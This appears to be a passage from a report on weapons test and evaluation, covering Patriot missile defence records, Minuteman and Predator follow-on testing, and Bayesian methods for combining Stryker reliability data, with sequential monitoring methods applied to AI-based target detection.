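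More data of the same kind would make an analyst more confident in the wrong answer. With ten times as many entries, 1,900 detections and 300 misses, the detection rate in the log would still be 86 per cent. Allowing for sampling error, the analyst would put the true rate between about 85 and 88 per cent, a range that excludes the correct answer. The Army's rule in 1991 added a further bias, because it could count unseen failures as successes. Under that rule the 15 unrecorded trucks would count as detections, and the rate would rise to 205 out of 235, or 87 per cent.

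The unit could correct the log by using a second sensor on only a random sample of flights. If searches on those flights showed that soldiers had noticed two thirds of the misses, analysts could apply that fraction to the rest of the month, provided that the second sensor didn't miss the same trucks.

### Friendly aircraft in 2003

The evidence on missile defence was better for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot crews had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened their defended areas. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and it judged the ninth a probable success.

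The Army called this nine-for-nine result a perfect record. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) reports an objection from Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information that the Army's own account listed 23 Iraqi launches. The Army's figure covers only missiles heading for places Patriot was guarding. Dividing by all 23 launches gives the share of the Iraqi attack that Patriot stopped, but it includes a missile that blew up soon after launch and did not need to be intercepted. The choice of denominator also affects the 1991 figures. Alpha Battery never fired at the Scud that hit the barracks, so a success rate calculated only over engagements leaves out Patriot's worst failure of the war.

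Patriot crews also shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three airmen. On 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery mistook it for a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The crew fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that several factors contributed, including a failure of the Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's coded radio query. The other aircraft was an American fighter. In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first.

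The board attributed the shootdowns partly to the volume of air traffic. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over an area with about 60 Patriot units. If every flight had passed every unit once, the units would have had nearly 2.5 million chances to misidentify friendly aircraft. The board put the real number in the millions, enough for even a very unlikely failure to occur.

Tests could hardly have measured such a failure rate directly, as a short calculation shows. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean record satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, so when *p* is small it is about 3/*n*. This result, known as the "rule of three", is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after *n*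 trials without a failure. The same calculation explains why the navy with the minehunting boat needed 59 finds in a row to show a miss rate below 5 per cent.

If testers had flown 300 friendly aircraft past a battery without a mistake, they could have ruled out a shootdown rate above 1 per cent, but a 1 per cent rate would produce 410 shootdowns in 41,000 flights. The actual rate was two in 41,000, or one in 20,500. To show that the rate was lower than that, testers would have needed about 61,500 flights without a shootdown. The same rule applies to the missile interceptions, though it is only rough for samples as small as nine. The exact calculation shows that nine successes in nine attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent.

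Combat can supply more flights than any test range, but only under the conditions that happen to occur. Testers can create the dangerous condition on purpose. Suppose, with invented rates, that identification equipment fails on one flight in 100, that the computer then mistakes one aircraft in 100 for a missile, and that crews fire in one such case in five. The result is one shootdown in 50,000 flights. Testers could switch off the equipment on several hundred flights to measure the second rate, then show the resulting false missiles to crews in a simulator to measure the third. They would need far fewer trials than the 150,000 flights without a shootdown required by the rule of three. The estimate would still depend on testers having identified the right chain of events.

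Training exercises had already exposed one link in that chain. The board wrote that the identification system had "performed very poorly" in the war and that many exercises had shown the same weakness. It was puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it properly. The war showed how much harm the weakness could do when combined with heavy air traffic and Patriot's other faults.

One of those faults was poor communication. Patriot batteries and other air-defence systems didn't reliably share what they detected, so a battery could be largely on its own. Another was that the system ran largely automatically and crews learned to trust its software, because its designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, which leave little time for thought. In 2003 there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile engaged. If the software had mistaken just one flight in 10,000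 for a missile, crews would have seen about four false missiles along with the nine real ones. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training. It also acknowledged that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the three incidents.

Later tests covered some of these conditions. In fiscal 2005, DOT&E wrote that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators loaded with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. DOT&E reported that the system's 2017 operational test included a simulator phase, a sustained operations phase, and flight tests in which Patriot intercepted all five targets.

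### What evaluators would need to record

A recorder has to run continuously without a crew member starting it. It also must not endanger the system, or commanders will leave it off again. Testers can check that the recorder is safe before fielding by running the weapon with it on for longer than any crew is likely to.

Each combat record needs to include the software version, the operating mode and the time since the last restart. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the 1991 conflict, and from 26 January crews in Israel ran the system in semi-automatic instead of automatic mode. A single success rate for the war therefore combines results from different software versions and operating modes. The same problem arises when developers update AI models during operations.

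The records must cover occasions when nothing happened, because an analyst cannot calculate how often Patriot misidentifies friendly aircraft without knowing how many it tracked and correctly left alone. At Dhahran, evaluators would have needed some of the raw radar signals as well as a full list of tracks, because the computer discarded every signal from outside the misplaced gate.

Ground truth has to come from outside the system. In 1991 the Israelis inspected impact sites soon after each attack and set up high-resolution cameras near Tel Aviv, although clouds hid many of the engagements. Inspectors should examine every site in the same way, whether or not a Patriot was fired, so that analysts can compare the two groups. If that is too expensive, a random sample of sites is better than a larger set that units chose to report.

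Evaluators should settle the scoring rules before the results are in, and the rules should allow for doubt. Hildreth suggested adding "probable kill", "probable miss" and "unknown" to the Army's categories. People outside the programme also need access to the data. In 1999 the Army's scores for individual engagements in the Gulf War were still secret. POGO, a US watchdog group, still had to rely on open-source reporting for *Exquisite Defense Fails in Practice*, its assessment of air defence in Operation Epic Fury, the recent campaign against Iran.

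Someone must be responsible for working out what the recordings mean for crews still using the system. The Israeli data of 11 February were good enough to predict that the system would fail after about 20 hours. If the project office had made that calculation and told crews to restart their computers twice a day, Alpha Battery could have kept its range gate on target with the old software.

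## Minuteman missiles and the Predator drone: testing after fielding before AI

The Patriot investigators had to rely on evidence from combat. The US Air Force has gathered more orderly evidence on some of its weapons by taking a few out of service and testing them. In DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2002*, director Thomas Christie wrote that testing should "not simply stop when a system goes into production or is deployed". He wanted continuous testing of everything in the inventory, two decades before Collins and Senechal. One method was "lead-the-fleet" testing, in which crews use a few aircraft or vehicles harder than the rest so that faults appear in those first. Army helicopter units had recently revived the practice.

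### Follow-on testing: triggers, money and reports

DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002) gives examples of follow-on operational tests prompted by fixes, upgrades, new threats and untested conditions. The Air Force planned one for new software in the ALR-56M, a receiver that warns pilots of enemy radars. The software was meant to correct known faults, handle newer threats and give pilots clearer information. Another follow-on test checked that cheaper electronics hadn't made the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a cluster bomb, perform worse. Later, a high-altitude drop of an improved version failed for an unrelated reason. The testers had no more of the new bombs, so they postponed that drop to the next follow-on test.

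The armed service runs the test through its independent test agency or a test unit in the command that uses the weapon. DOT&E approves the plan if the system is under its oversight. The Air Force often calls this kind of testing "force development evaluation".

The U.S. Code requires a system's own budget to cover its initial operational test, but it doesn't mention follow-on tests in that provision. In 2001 programmes generally paid for their own tests and for much of the upkeep of the test ranges. DOT&E called this a disincentive, since managers could save money by testing less. The incentive to test is probably weaker still after full production begins, when no production decision depends on the result.

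DOT&E's report on the initial test also goes to two under secretaries, and Congress must receive the same text as the Pentagon. Reports on follow-on tests are rarer. In fiscal 2011, DOT&E oversaw 311 programmes and issued 13 reports for full-production decisions and three on follow-on tests.

Testing also improves a weapon only if someone acts on the findings. A Navy test report on the Joint Standoff Weapon, a glide bomb, advised the programme office to study whether to correct an error in how the bomb estimated wind. Nobody acted on the advice, and DOT&E blamed this for bombs that missed their targets in Iraq in early 2001.

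### Drawing missiles from the silos

The United States first deployed the Minuteman III, a nuclear-armed intercontinental missile, in 1970 and expected it to serve for ten years. It still keeps 400 of them in underground silos, according to GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025). A missile sitting in a silo produces no data about how it flies, so the Air Force launches a few each year without their warheads.

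The Air Force chooses each missile at random from one of the three bases. Crews remove it from its silo and reassemble it at Vandenberg in California, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *Minuteman III test launch validates reliability of ICBM force* (2015). The missile carries a test version of the re-entry vehicle, the cone that normally holds the warhead, and flies to Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. A specialist test squadron directs the launch. The Defense Department, the Department of Energy and the command responsible for nuclear operations all use the data, according to Aerospace Testing International (2015).

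The flights are used to estimate the missiles' reliability (the share that would work) and accuracy (how close they would land to their targets). Random selection makes these estimates apply to the whole force. If a base could choose which missile to send, it might pick one that had just come back from maintenance, and a successful flight would be weak evidence that the others work.

The weakness of this testing is its small sample. In 2002 the Air Force was flying three Minuteman missiles a year. By the calculation used for Patriot, three successes in three flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent. Fifteen successes in fifteen flights over five years would lower that limit to 18 per cent. Combining five years of flights is reasonable if the missiles change slowly.

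Ageing is usually slow enough to track in this way, though small samples can miss it. In an invented example, reliability falls from 95 to 80 per cent, and evaluators investigate whenever three or more of the last 15 flights have failed. At 95 per cent reliability, any given set of 15 flights has about a 4 per cent chance of causing a false alarm. At 80 per cent, it has a 60 per cent chance of triggering an investigation. With five flights a year, evaluators would have 25 results in five years. If they investigated after four or more failures in those 25 flights, the chance of a false alarm would be about the same, but the chance of detecting the decline would rise to 77 per cent. Engineers also inspect the missiles directly. They had seen signs of age in the rocket motors and projected that the motors would begin to deteriorate in 2002, so the Air Force had them remanufactured.

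The Air Force tests fielded air-to-air missiles in a similar way. In its Weapons System Evaluation Program, crews from operational squadrons fire them at target drones, so evaluators can judge the missile, the aircraft and the crew together. A Minuteman test flight covers less of the real system, because the missile is launched from a test silo in California rather than its own silo. Air Force officials told GAO that the ground electronics were among the unknowns in keeping Minuteman running until 2050.

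Each flight also uses up a missile and scarce parts. In March 2020 the Secretary of Defense allowed the Air Force to fly fewer tests to save parts for later ones. Delays to the replacement missile, Sentinel, mean the flights must now continue until 2045, but GAO found in 2025 that the Air Force had no plan for them after 2030. The Air Force agreed to write one. The supply of parts was still a concern in February 2026, according to Air Force Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026).

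The launches also have a political purpose. In Minot Daily News' *Unarmed Minuteman III ICBM launched from Airborne Navy aircraft* (2020), the test squadron's commander says the most important reason for them is the message they send to allies and adversaries. This purpose has probably helped the programme last so long, and few other follow-on tests have such support.

### A guidance error that took seven flights to find

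In the 1990s the Air Force began replacing the ageing electronics in the Minuteman's guidance system, including its computer. In December 1999 DOT&E judged the new equipment effective and suitable, but warned that two test flights were too few to confirm its accuracy and reliability. The Air Force started full production that month.

Accuracy was still uncertain after two more flights, so the office required another three. It agreed to use flights already scheduled for the yearly programme, as long as those missiles carried the new guidance equipment. After seven flights in all, the Air Force accepted that the missiles were not landing as accurately as expected.

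A review team found two main errors in the software. In some navigation calculations, the computer cut off digits that it should have rounded, much as Patriot's clock had done. The calculations that control which way the re-entry vehicle points at release also included a small unwanted velocity. The Air Force flew a corrected version on 7 June 2002, and the first results suggested that the missiles no longer landed consistently long or short.

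Two flights were too few to distinguish a shift caused by the software from chance. The uncertainty in the average landing point shrinks with the square root of the number of flights. If the software shifted that average by one standard deviation, the typical scatter of a single missile, the shift would be only 1.4 times the uncertainty after two flights, and chance could easily explain it. After seven flights, the shift would be 2.6 times the uncertainty, which is hard to put down to chance.

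Luck also played a part in finding the two errors. On the route from Vandenberg to Kwajalein they reinforced each other, while on other routes they might only have scattered the missiles more widely. DOT&E called this fortunate and noted that the government might not want to rely on chance in future. The review team recommended flying five missiles a year instead of three for at least five years. More flights would help find most faults, but the Air Force varied only the missile, not the route. If the errors had cancelled out on that route, even a large random sample of missiles might not have revealed them.

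### Predator: failed in testing, used in war

The Predator is a slow, remotely piloted aircraft that sends live video to its crew on the ground. It began in 1994 as a technology demonstration, and the Air Force kept sending the demonstration aircraft on operations after the project ended. By the initial operational test in October 2000, the Air Force had bought all 12 systems it originally planned to buy, each with four aircraft and a ground station.

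The test took place in Nevada and included seven days of continuous operations. The Predator system was supposed to keep an aircraft over a target 400 nautical miles away 75 per cent of the time. Testers estimated that it could manage 60 per cent, and only with a handover procedure that the Air Force banned shortly afterwards. Errors in locating targets were about twice the permitted size. Crews needed to fly sorties of at least 20 hours, but the aircraft needed preventive maintenance every 19.4 hours on average. Bad weather and lost range time cut flying hours to nearly half the planned number, though DOT&E still considered the test adequate to support its conclusions.

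The office reported in September 2001 that the Predator was "not operationally effective or suitable" as tested. The Air Force's own testers saw the same limitations but called the drone effective and suitable, with reservations. US forces were already using the aircraft in Afghanistan when Inside Defense reported the disagreement.

The Predator's success there did not contradict the test, because DOT&E had judged the aircraft against the Air Force's written requirements, which included searching large areas, supporting air strikes and providing continuous coverage. The office also said that the aircraft could do useful reconnaissance if weather and enemy defences didn't interfere. Commanders used it within those limits, and crews found ways around many of its faults. The list of conditions in which the aircraft would struggle was therefore more useful to them than the verdict of "not effective".

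Some of those conditions did occur in war. Images taken from high altitude could be poor, so crews sometimes flew lower, where air defences could reach them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* reports that the Pentagon acknowledged losing about 20 aircraft since the programme began. An Air Force official said most were lost over enemy territory.

The test in 2000 covered only an unarmed Predator. In 2001 the Air Force began launching Hellfire missiles from the aircraft in trials it described as experimental, and DOT&E received no results from them. By the end of fiscal 2002, crews had used armed Predators extensively in Afghanistan, while testers were still writing test plans for that version. The war had also left the testers with few aircraft to test.

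Later testing dealt mostly with individual upgrades. An Air Force test detachment tested new ground station software, a radar mode for moving targets, and a way to transfer control of an aircraft between ground stations. The Air Force also started using de-icing wings, which it had barred from the 2000 test because of a safety problem. Neither DOT&E's *RQ/MQ-1 and MQ-9 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System*, for fiscal 2003, nor the office's entry for the following year records a full operational test of the armed version. The Air Force received its hundredth Predator in fiscal 2004. Testing had helped to improve the aircraft, but it had little visible influence on decisions to buy or use more of them.

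### Early fielding reports

In 2006 Congress required DOT&E to report on major systems that the Pentagon sends into use before it has decided on full production. Under the U.S. Code, the office must send this report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress "as soon as practicable" after the decision to use the system or to release procurement money early. The report must answer the same questions as the one on the initial test. Troops and Congress can therefore learn about gaps in the evidence from an early fielding report, but the Pentagon doesn't have to wait for it before deploying the system.

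The first three of these reports included one on the Stryker Mobile Gun System, an armoured vehicle. In fiscal 2010 DOT&E delivered another on the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship. The office also set up contacts in each combatant command, the headquarters that run US operations, so that commanders could get its findings. A similar report on the Predator could have given commanders in Afghanistan a list of the known faults, but the requirement came five years too late.

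The Predator's larger successor, the MQ-9, shows why Congress might have wanted such warnings. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2004 report, *RQ/MQ-1 and MQ-9 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle System*, the Air Force planned to order 23 of 55 aircraft before the initial operational test, and might send some into combat before any dedicated operational testing. When DOT&E reported on that test in March 2009, the MQ-9 was already in use in Afghanistan. The office judged the aircraft suitable, and effective at attacking targets, but could not assess how well it found them because the radar was not yet properly integrated.

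The reporting duty applies only before the full-production decision. If the army in the drone example had already made that decision, a new version of the image-recognition model would not require another early fielding report, no matter how differently it behaved.

### What would work for a system that learns

Random sampling would still be useful for the reconnaissance drone, but evaluators would learn more by sampling flights than by sampling drones. Minuteman missiles differ in age, storage and workmanship, so it makes sense to sample individual missiles. Drones that carry the same model share its errors, so testing a second drone might reveal a scratched lens or a missed update but would add little about the model itself. The flights could be sampled as in the correction of the unit's log, but across different units, places and seasons. Testing doesn't destroy the drone, so evaluators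 could run far more than three flights a year.

The yearly schedule would not work with a new model every month, because three flights a year would test at most three of the 12 versions. After five years, evaluators would have 15 results from as many as 15 different models, nearly all of them out of use. A single success rate would combine results from different versions, as it did with Patriot in 1991.

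Follow-on testing of software was slow even when releases were rare. Developmental testing of the new ALR-56M software began in early 1998, and operational testers still hadn't finished in February 2002. A model retrained every month would have gone through about 48 versions in that time. Christie complained in the fiscal 2002 report that one major programme office had implied its initial operational test was irrelevant after 18 months because the system had changed so much, an argument the drone's developers could make after a month.

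Christie's answer was to hire enough testers to keep checking performance as systems changed. Under the Pentagon's current instruction, a new model or new terrain can already justify a follow-on test. The drone's testers would also need a deadline, because the unit that reaches the snow in May can't wait until the following January to learn how many trucks the drone fails to detect.

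## Stryker vehicles: combining evidence from many tests with Bayesian statistics

When developers release a new model every month, evaluators get only a few results on each version and may want to use evidence from earlier versions too. Collins and Senechal suggested combining the evidence with Bayesian statistics. Defence statisticians have worked out the method mainly on the Stryker, a wheeled armoured vehicle that the US Army tested in 2003. Their problem was simpler because the vehicle hardly changed between tests.

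### Eight vehicles on a common chassis

The basic Stryker carries a squad of nine soldiers. The Army built eight other variants on the same chassis with different equipment, such as a mortar or a mine plough. It required each variant to average 1,000 miles between "system aborts", failures that put a vehicle out of service or keep it from entering service.

In developmental testing, drivers covered 192,793 miles in seven variants and had 131 aborts. In the operational test, typical users drove eight variants for two weeks, covering 66,749 miles with 68 aborts. Evaluators normally divided miles by aborts for each variant, using only the operational test. That kept the estimate close to real use but left out three quarters of the miles.

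It also gave some odd results, such as an estimate of 8,494 miles between aborts for the commander's vehicle, because vehicles of that variant had one abort in a combined 8,494 miles. No single commander's vehicle had driven more than about 2,000 miles, and the variant had averaged about 2,200 miles between aborts in developmental testing. In 2004 a National Academies panel on the Stryker repeated the 1998 panel's call for an archive of test data and also called for formal methods to combine the data.

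Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, tried this with a hierarchical model. The model gives each of the eight variants its own reliability but treats these values as draws from a common distribution estimated from the data. The fewer results a variant has, the more its estimate is pulled towards the rest of the family. A single multiplier, the same for every variant, represents the change from developmental to operational conditions. The multiplier was estimated at 0.83, meaning that vehicles went about 17 per cent less far between aborts in the operational test. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.53 to 1.26, so they may in fact have gone further.

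The table gives miles between aborts, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Variant | Developmental test, simple average | Aborts in operational test | Operational test alone | Both tests combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry carrier | 1,580 | 35 | 857 (616–1,230) | 1,302 (864–1,960) |
| Engineer vehicle | 717 | 13 | 290 (170–545) | 608 (344–1,043) |
| Anti-tank vehicle | 1,770 | 12 | 861 (493–1,667) | 1,541 (870–2,649) |
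| Mortar carrier | 529 | 4 | 1,130 (441–4,148) | 1,175 (504–2,412) |
| Reconnaissance vehicle | 2,158 | 2 | 2,687 (743–22,187) | 2,130 (1,038–4,185) |
| Commander's vehicle | 2,196 | 1 | 8,494 (1,525–335,495) | 2,664 (1,291–5,346) |
| Fire support vehicle | 2,217 | 1 | 2,306 (414–91,082) | 2,114 (994–4,247) |
| Ambulance | Not tested | 0 | At least 657 | 2,529 (751–7,245) |

The combined analysis helped most where the operational test had produced few aborts. The upper limit for the commander's vehicle fell from 335,495 miles to 5,346. The analysis also produced an estimate for the ambulance, which had no observed failures, but nearly all the information behind that estimate came from the other seven variants.

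For the infantry carrier, which had plenty of operational data, the interval became wider. Its estimate also rose from 857 miles to 1,302, above the 1,000-mile requirement. The rise can't be credited to the extra data alone, because Dickinson and colleagues also changed the statistical distribution. The traditional calculation uses an exponential distribution, in which a vehicle is equally likely to abort in any mile. They used a Weibull distribution, which fitted the data better and in which an abort becomes less likely the further a vehicle has gone since its last one. Runs that end without an abort then raise the estimate more, and 23 of the infantry carrier's 58 runs in the operational test ended that way.

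Combining the published totals using the exponential distribution and one common multiplier gives an estimate of about 930 miles for the infantry carrier, which is below the requirement. A non-Bayesian analysis using the Weibull distribution gave 1,149 miles. So the choice of distribution, more than the developmental data, raised the estimate above the requirement.

The common multiplier is also questionable, because it applies the same proportional loss to every variant. The infantry carrier, engineer vehicle and anti-tank vehicle had 60 of the 68 operational aborts, and all three went only about 40 to 55 per cent as far between aborts as they had in developmental testing. The model's estimate for the engineer vehicle, 608 miles, lies outside the interval from the operational test alone. The engineer vehicle falls short of the requirement on either estimate, but a similar shift in another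 programme could hide a fault that appears only when soldiers use the system.

### Updating a detection rate

Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what analysts believe about an unknown quantity before they see new data. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, the distribution they should hold afterwards. If θ is the unknown quantity, the rule is

*p*(θ | data) = *p*(data | θ) × *p*(θ) / *p*(data).

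The first term on the right is the likelihood, the probability of getting these data if θ had a particular value. The second is the prior. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one.

For a system that either succeeds or fails in each trial, analysts describe the success rate with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the prior Beta(*a*, *b*) becomes Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *f*), whose mean is (*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *s* + *f*). Theimer (2022) explains in *Bayesian Model Checking* that the prior works like extra trials with *a* successes and *b* failures.

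Suppose a truck detector must find at least 90 per cent of trucks. Analysts start with the flat prior Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. The detector finds 45 of 50 trucks in developmental testing. Because contractors ran those trials in easy conditions, the analysts count each result as half a trial, which adds 22.5 successes and 2.5 failures. The detector then finds 28 of 30 trucks in the operational test, where each result counts in full. In the field, crews log 190 detections and 30 misses, and the analysts count each of these as half a trial too.

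| After | Distribution | Mean detection rate | Probability that the true rate is at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 10% |
| Developmental test, half weight | Beta(23.5, 3.5) | 0.870 | 37% |
| Operational test, full weight | Beta(51.5, 5.5) | 0.904 | 58% |
| Field log, half weight | Beta(146.5, 20.5) | 0.877 | 19% |

After the operational test, the mean is above the requirement, but the probability that the detector meets the requirement is only 58 per cent. An official who looked only at the mean would therefore accept a detector that would fail an 80 per cent confidence threshold.

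Sieck and Kolsti (2023), in *Bayesian Methods in Test and Evaluation*, regard such direct statements of probability as a major advantage. They worked at a Pentagon-backed centre that advises programmes on test statistics. A conventional 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95 per cent of repeated tests. Decision makers often read it as a 95 per cent probability that the value lies in this particular interval. A Bayesian interval does give them that probability, provided that they accept the model and the prior.

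The field log has the most influence on the last row because, even at half weight, it counts as 110 trials, compared with 30 for the operational test. Halving its weight makes the analysts less certain, but it doesn't correct for the trucks missing from the log because nobody saw them.

### Choosing the discount

The half weights in the example are a simple case of a power prior. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* defines it as

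π(θ | *D*₀, *a*₀) ∝ *L*(θ | *D*₀)^*a*₀ × π₀(θ),

where *D*₀ is the earlier data, *L* is its likelihood, π₀ is the prior before any data, and the weight *a*₀ lies between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 ignores the old data, and a weight of 1 treats them like new data. For the developmental test the likelihood is proportional to θ⁴⁵(1 − θ)⁵. Raised to the power 0.5, it becomes θ²²·⁵(1 − θ)²·⁵, hence the 22.5 successes and 2.5 failures.

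The conclusion can depend heavily on this weight. The next table keeps the operational test at full weight and varies the weight on the developmental test and the field log.

| Weight on other evidence | Mean detection rate | Probability that the true rate is at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.906 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 0.890 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.877 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.874 | 8% |

The mean moves by only about three percentage points, but the probability falls from 61 to 8 per cent, so the extra evidence counts against the detector here. If the developmental results had been better than the operational ones, a programme office would have had reason to argue for a high weight.

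Medical statisticians use the same method to reuse patient data from earlier trials, and they have the same difficulty choosing how much weight to give the old data. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* notes that the weight matters and that experts can find it hard to specify. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* describes one remedy, which is to repeat the analysis with several fixed weights. Another is to treat the weight as unknown and estimate it along with the model's other parameters, so that old data count for less when they disagree with new data.

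Freeman and Kerr (2023), in *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)*, describe work that compared these options on the Stryker data. Analysts have to refit the whole hierarchical model whenever new results arrive. With fixed discounts, the posterior from one phase becomes the prior for the next, which suits a programme that tests continually, but someone has to choose each discount. Estimating the weight with a normalized power prior requires fewer assumptions but much more computing. It also requires enough new data to show whether the phases agree, and analysts usually want to borrow earlier data because they have too little new data.

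In *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation* (2025), Krometis, Provost and colleagues later measured how each assumption affected the Stryker results. They concluded that the methods were promising but that analysts must be able to justify their assumptions.

### Disputes over the prior

Critics object that a programme can choose a prior that guarantees a pass. Theimer illustrates this with a system that must work at least 90 per cent of the time. A confident developer starts with a Beta(99, 1) prior, equivalent to 99 successes and one failure before the test. The system succeeds in only 68 of 80 trials, or 85 per cent. The posterior mean is still 167/180, or 93 per cent, and the analysis supports accepting the system.

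Theimer's remedy is a check devised by the statistician George Box. Analysts calculate how probable each possible test result was under the prior, then add up the probabilities of the actual result and of every result that was no more likely. If the total is below 5 per cent, the prior and the data don't fit together. With 85 per cent success, the check rejects the confident prior after 20, 40 or 80 trials. With 95 per cent success, it rejects that prior only after 80, so a small test can miss a modest exaggeration. The check doesn't give analysts a better prior. Theimer advises them to consult an expert and warns against using the same data both to build a new model and to test it.

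Sieck and Kolsti try to prevent the problem earlier, with five questions for test leaders to ask:

1. Did an expert in Bayesian analysis help?
2. When did the team set the prior?
3. What information went into it, and how does it allow for differences from the new test?
4. How strong is it compared with the data to come?
5. What happens to the conclusion under other priors?

They want the team to set the prior before anyone sees the data, and to record that all the stakeholders represented on the team agreed to it. They also want at least one analysis with an informative prior and one with a prior that contributes almost no information. If the two lead to different decisions, the team has too little data, and the official can pay for more testing or knowingly accept the risk. *Bayesian Methods*, guidance from the operational testing office (DOT&E), adds that the test plan must set out the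 analysis in advance. It rules out priors so strong that operational data could hardly change the answer.

These rules make it harder to adjust a prior after a bad result. They do less to guard against optimism that everyone shares beforehand, and they don't say how to choose the weight if the programme office wants 0.8 and the independent testers want 0.2. The pair of analyses is the better safeguard, because an outsider can see how much of the conclusion depends on the prior.

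An assumption can also shape the result without appearing in the prior's numbers. In *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman analysed an invented family of four vehicles that engineers repaired between three rounds of testing. Their Bayesian model showed every vehicle becoming more reliable, while the traditional analysis showed this for only two. But the model required reliability to increase between rounds, so a manager who saw only a graph of the results could wrongly conclude that the tests alone had shown the improvement. Fronczyk and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and say analysts could drop it.

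In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only what they can defend, for example that they are 70 per cent sure a program fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Analysts then consider every prior that fits this statement, instead of choosing one, and report the worst result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives such worst cases for the probability that safety-critical software will keep running without failure. This method limits how much a developer's optimism can improve the result, but the 70 per cent figure is still someone's judgement, and the worst case may be too pessimistic to support any decision.

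Another objection is that the beta calculation treats results as exchangeable, meaning that their order, and which flight or test they came from, carries no information, whereas real sightings come in clusters. Suppose the 220 sightings in the field log came from 22 flights with ten trucks each, and results within a flight had a correlation of 0.2 because the weather and crew were the same. The log would then be worth 220/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 79 independent sightings, before any discount for relevance. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) proposes a wider model that allows for such dependence. Test and field results aren't exchangeable with each other either, which the discount roughly allows for.

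### Looking at the results repeatedly

Continuous evaluation also means checking the data many times, which raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose the detector finds exactly 90 per cent of trucks, and testers raise an alarm if the results are so far from 90 per cent that chance would produce a gap that large no more than one time in 20. The risk of a false alarm is 5 per cent if they check once, but about 14 per cent if they check five times as the data build up and apply the same threshold each time.

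The figure comes from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, which gives 19 per cent for ten looks and 37 per cent for 100. With five separate experiments, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵). The risk is lower with five looks at one experiment because each look includes the data from earlier looks. If testers never stopped looking, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

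Testers who know how many times they will look at the data can use a stricter threshold at each look. For five equally spaced looks, a threshold of about 1.6 per cent keeps the overall risk at 5 per cent.

In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published a method for checking the results after every trial. In his sequential probability ratio test, testers choose two detection rates to distinguish, say 90 per cent for a good detector and 80 per cent for a bad one. After each trial, they update the ratio of the results' probability at the good rate to their probability at the bad rate. Every find multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and every miss multiplies it by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. To keep the risks of accepting a bad detector and rejecting a good one at about 5 per cent each, they accept the detector when the ratio reaches 19 and reject it when the ratio falls to 1/19. A detector would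 pass if it found the first 25 trucks and fail if it missed the first five.

By Wald's approximation, a sequential test would need about 72 trials on average for a detector with a true rate of 90 per cent, and about 60 for one with a true rate of 80 per cent. A fixed-sample test with the same error risks would need about 130. In a 2022 case study listed in the Test Science Research Document Library, Medlin and colleagues point out that sequential analysis began in military ballistics testing but that the Pentagon now underuses it.

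Wald's test ends with a decision, but monitoring a fielded system may have no planned end. Newer methods allow for this. One works like a bet against the claim that the detector finds at least 90 per cent of trucks. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 8/9 after each find and doubles it after each miss. If the claim is true, the stake doesn't grow on average, since 0.9 × 8/9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1. By Ville's inequality, a theorem about such bets, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however often the evaluator checks it.

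The field log of 190 finds and 30 misses would leave the evaluator with a stake of about 0.2, too low to raise an alarm. If the crews had overlooked another 15 misses, the complete record would raise the stake to about 6,700, far above the alarm threshold of 20.

A confidence sequence does the same job for estimates. It is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with at least a 95 per cent chance that all of them contain the true rate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how AI models work, gives a simple version. After *n* trials the interval extends on each side of the observed rate by

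√[ln(2/δₙ) / 2*n*], where δₙ = 6δ/(π²*n*²)

and δ is the permitted risk of error, here 0.05. After 220 sightings that is about 18 percentage points either way, whereas an ordinary interval for a single look would extend about 4.5. After 10,000 sightings it is still 3.4 points. More refined versions are narrower, but evaluators always pay something for permission to look whenever they like.

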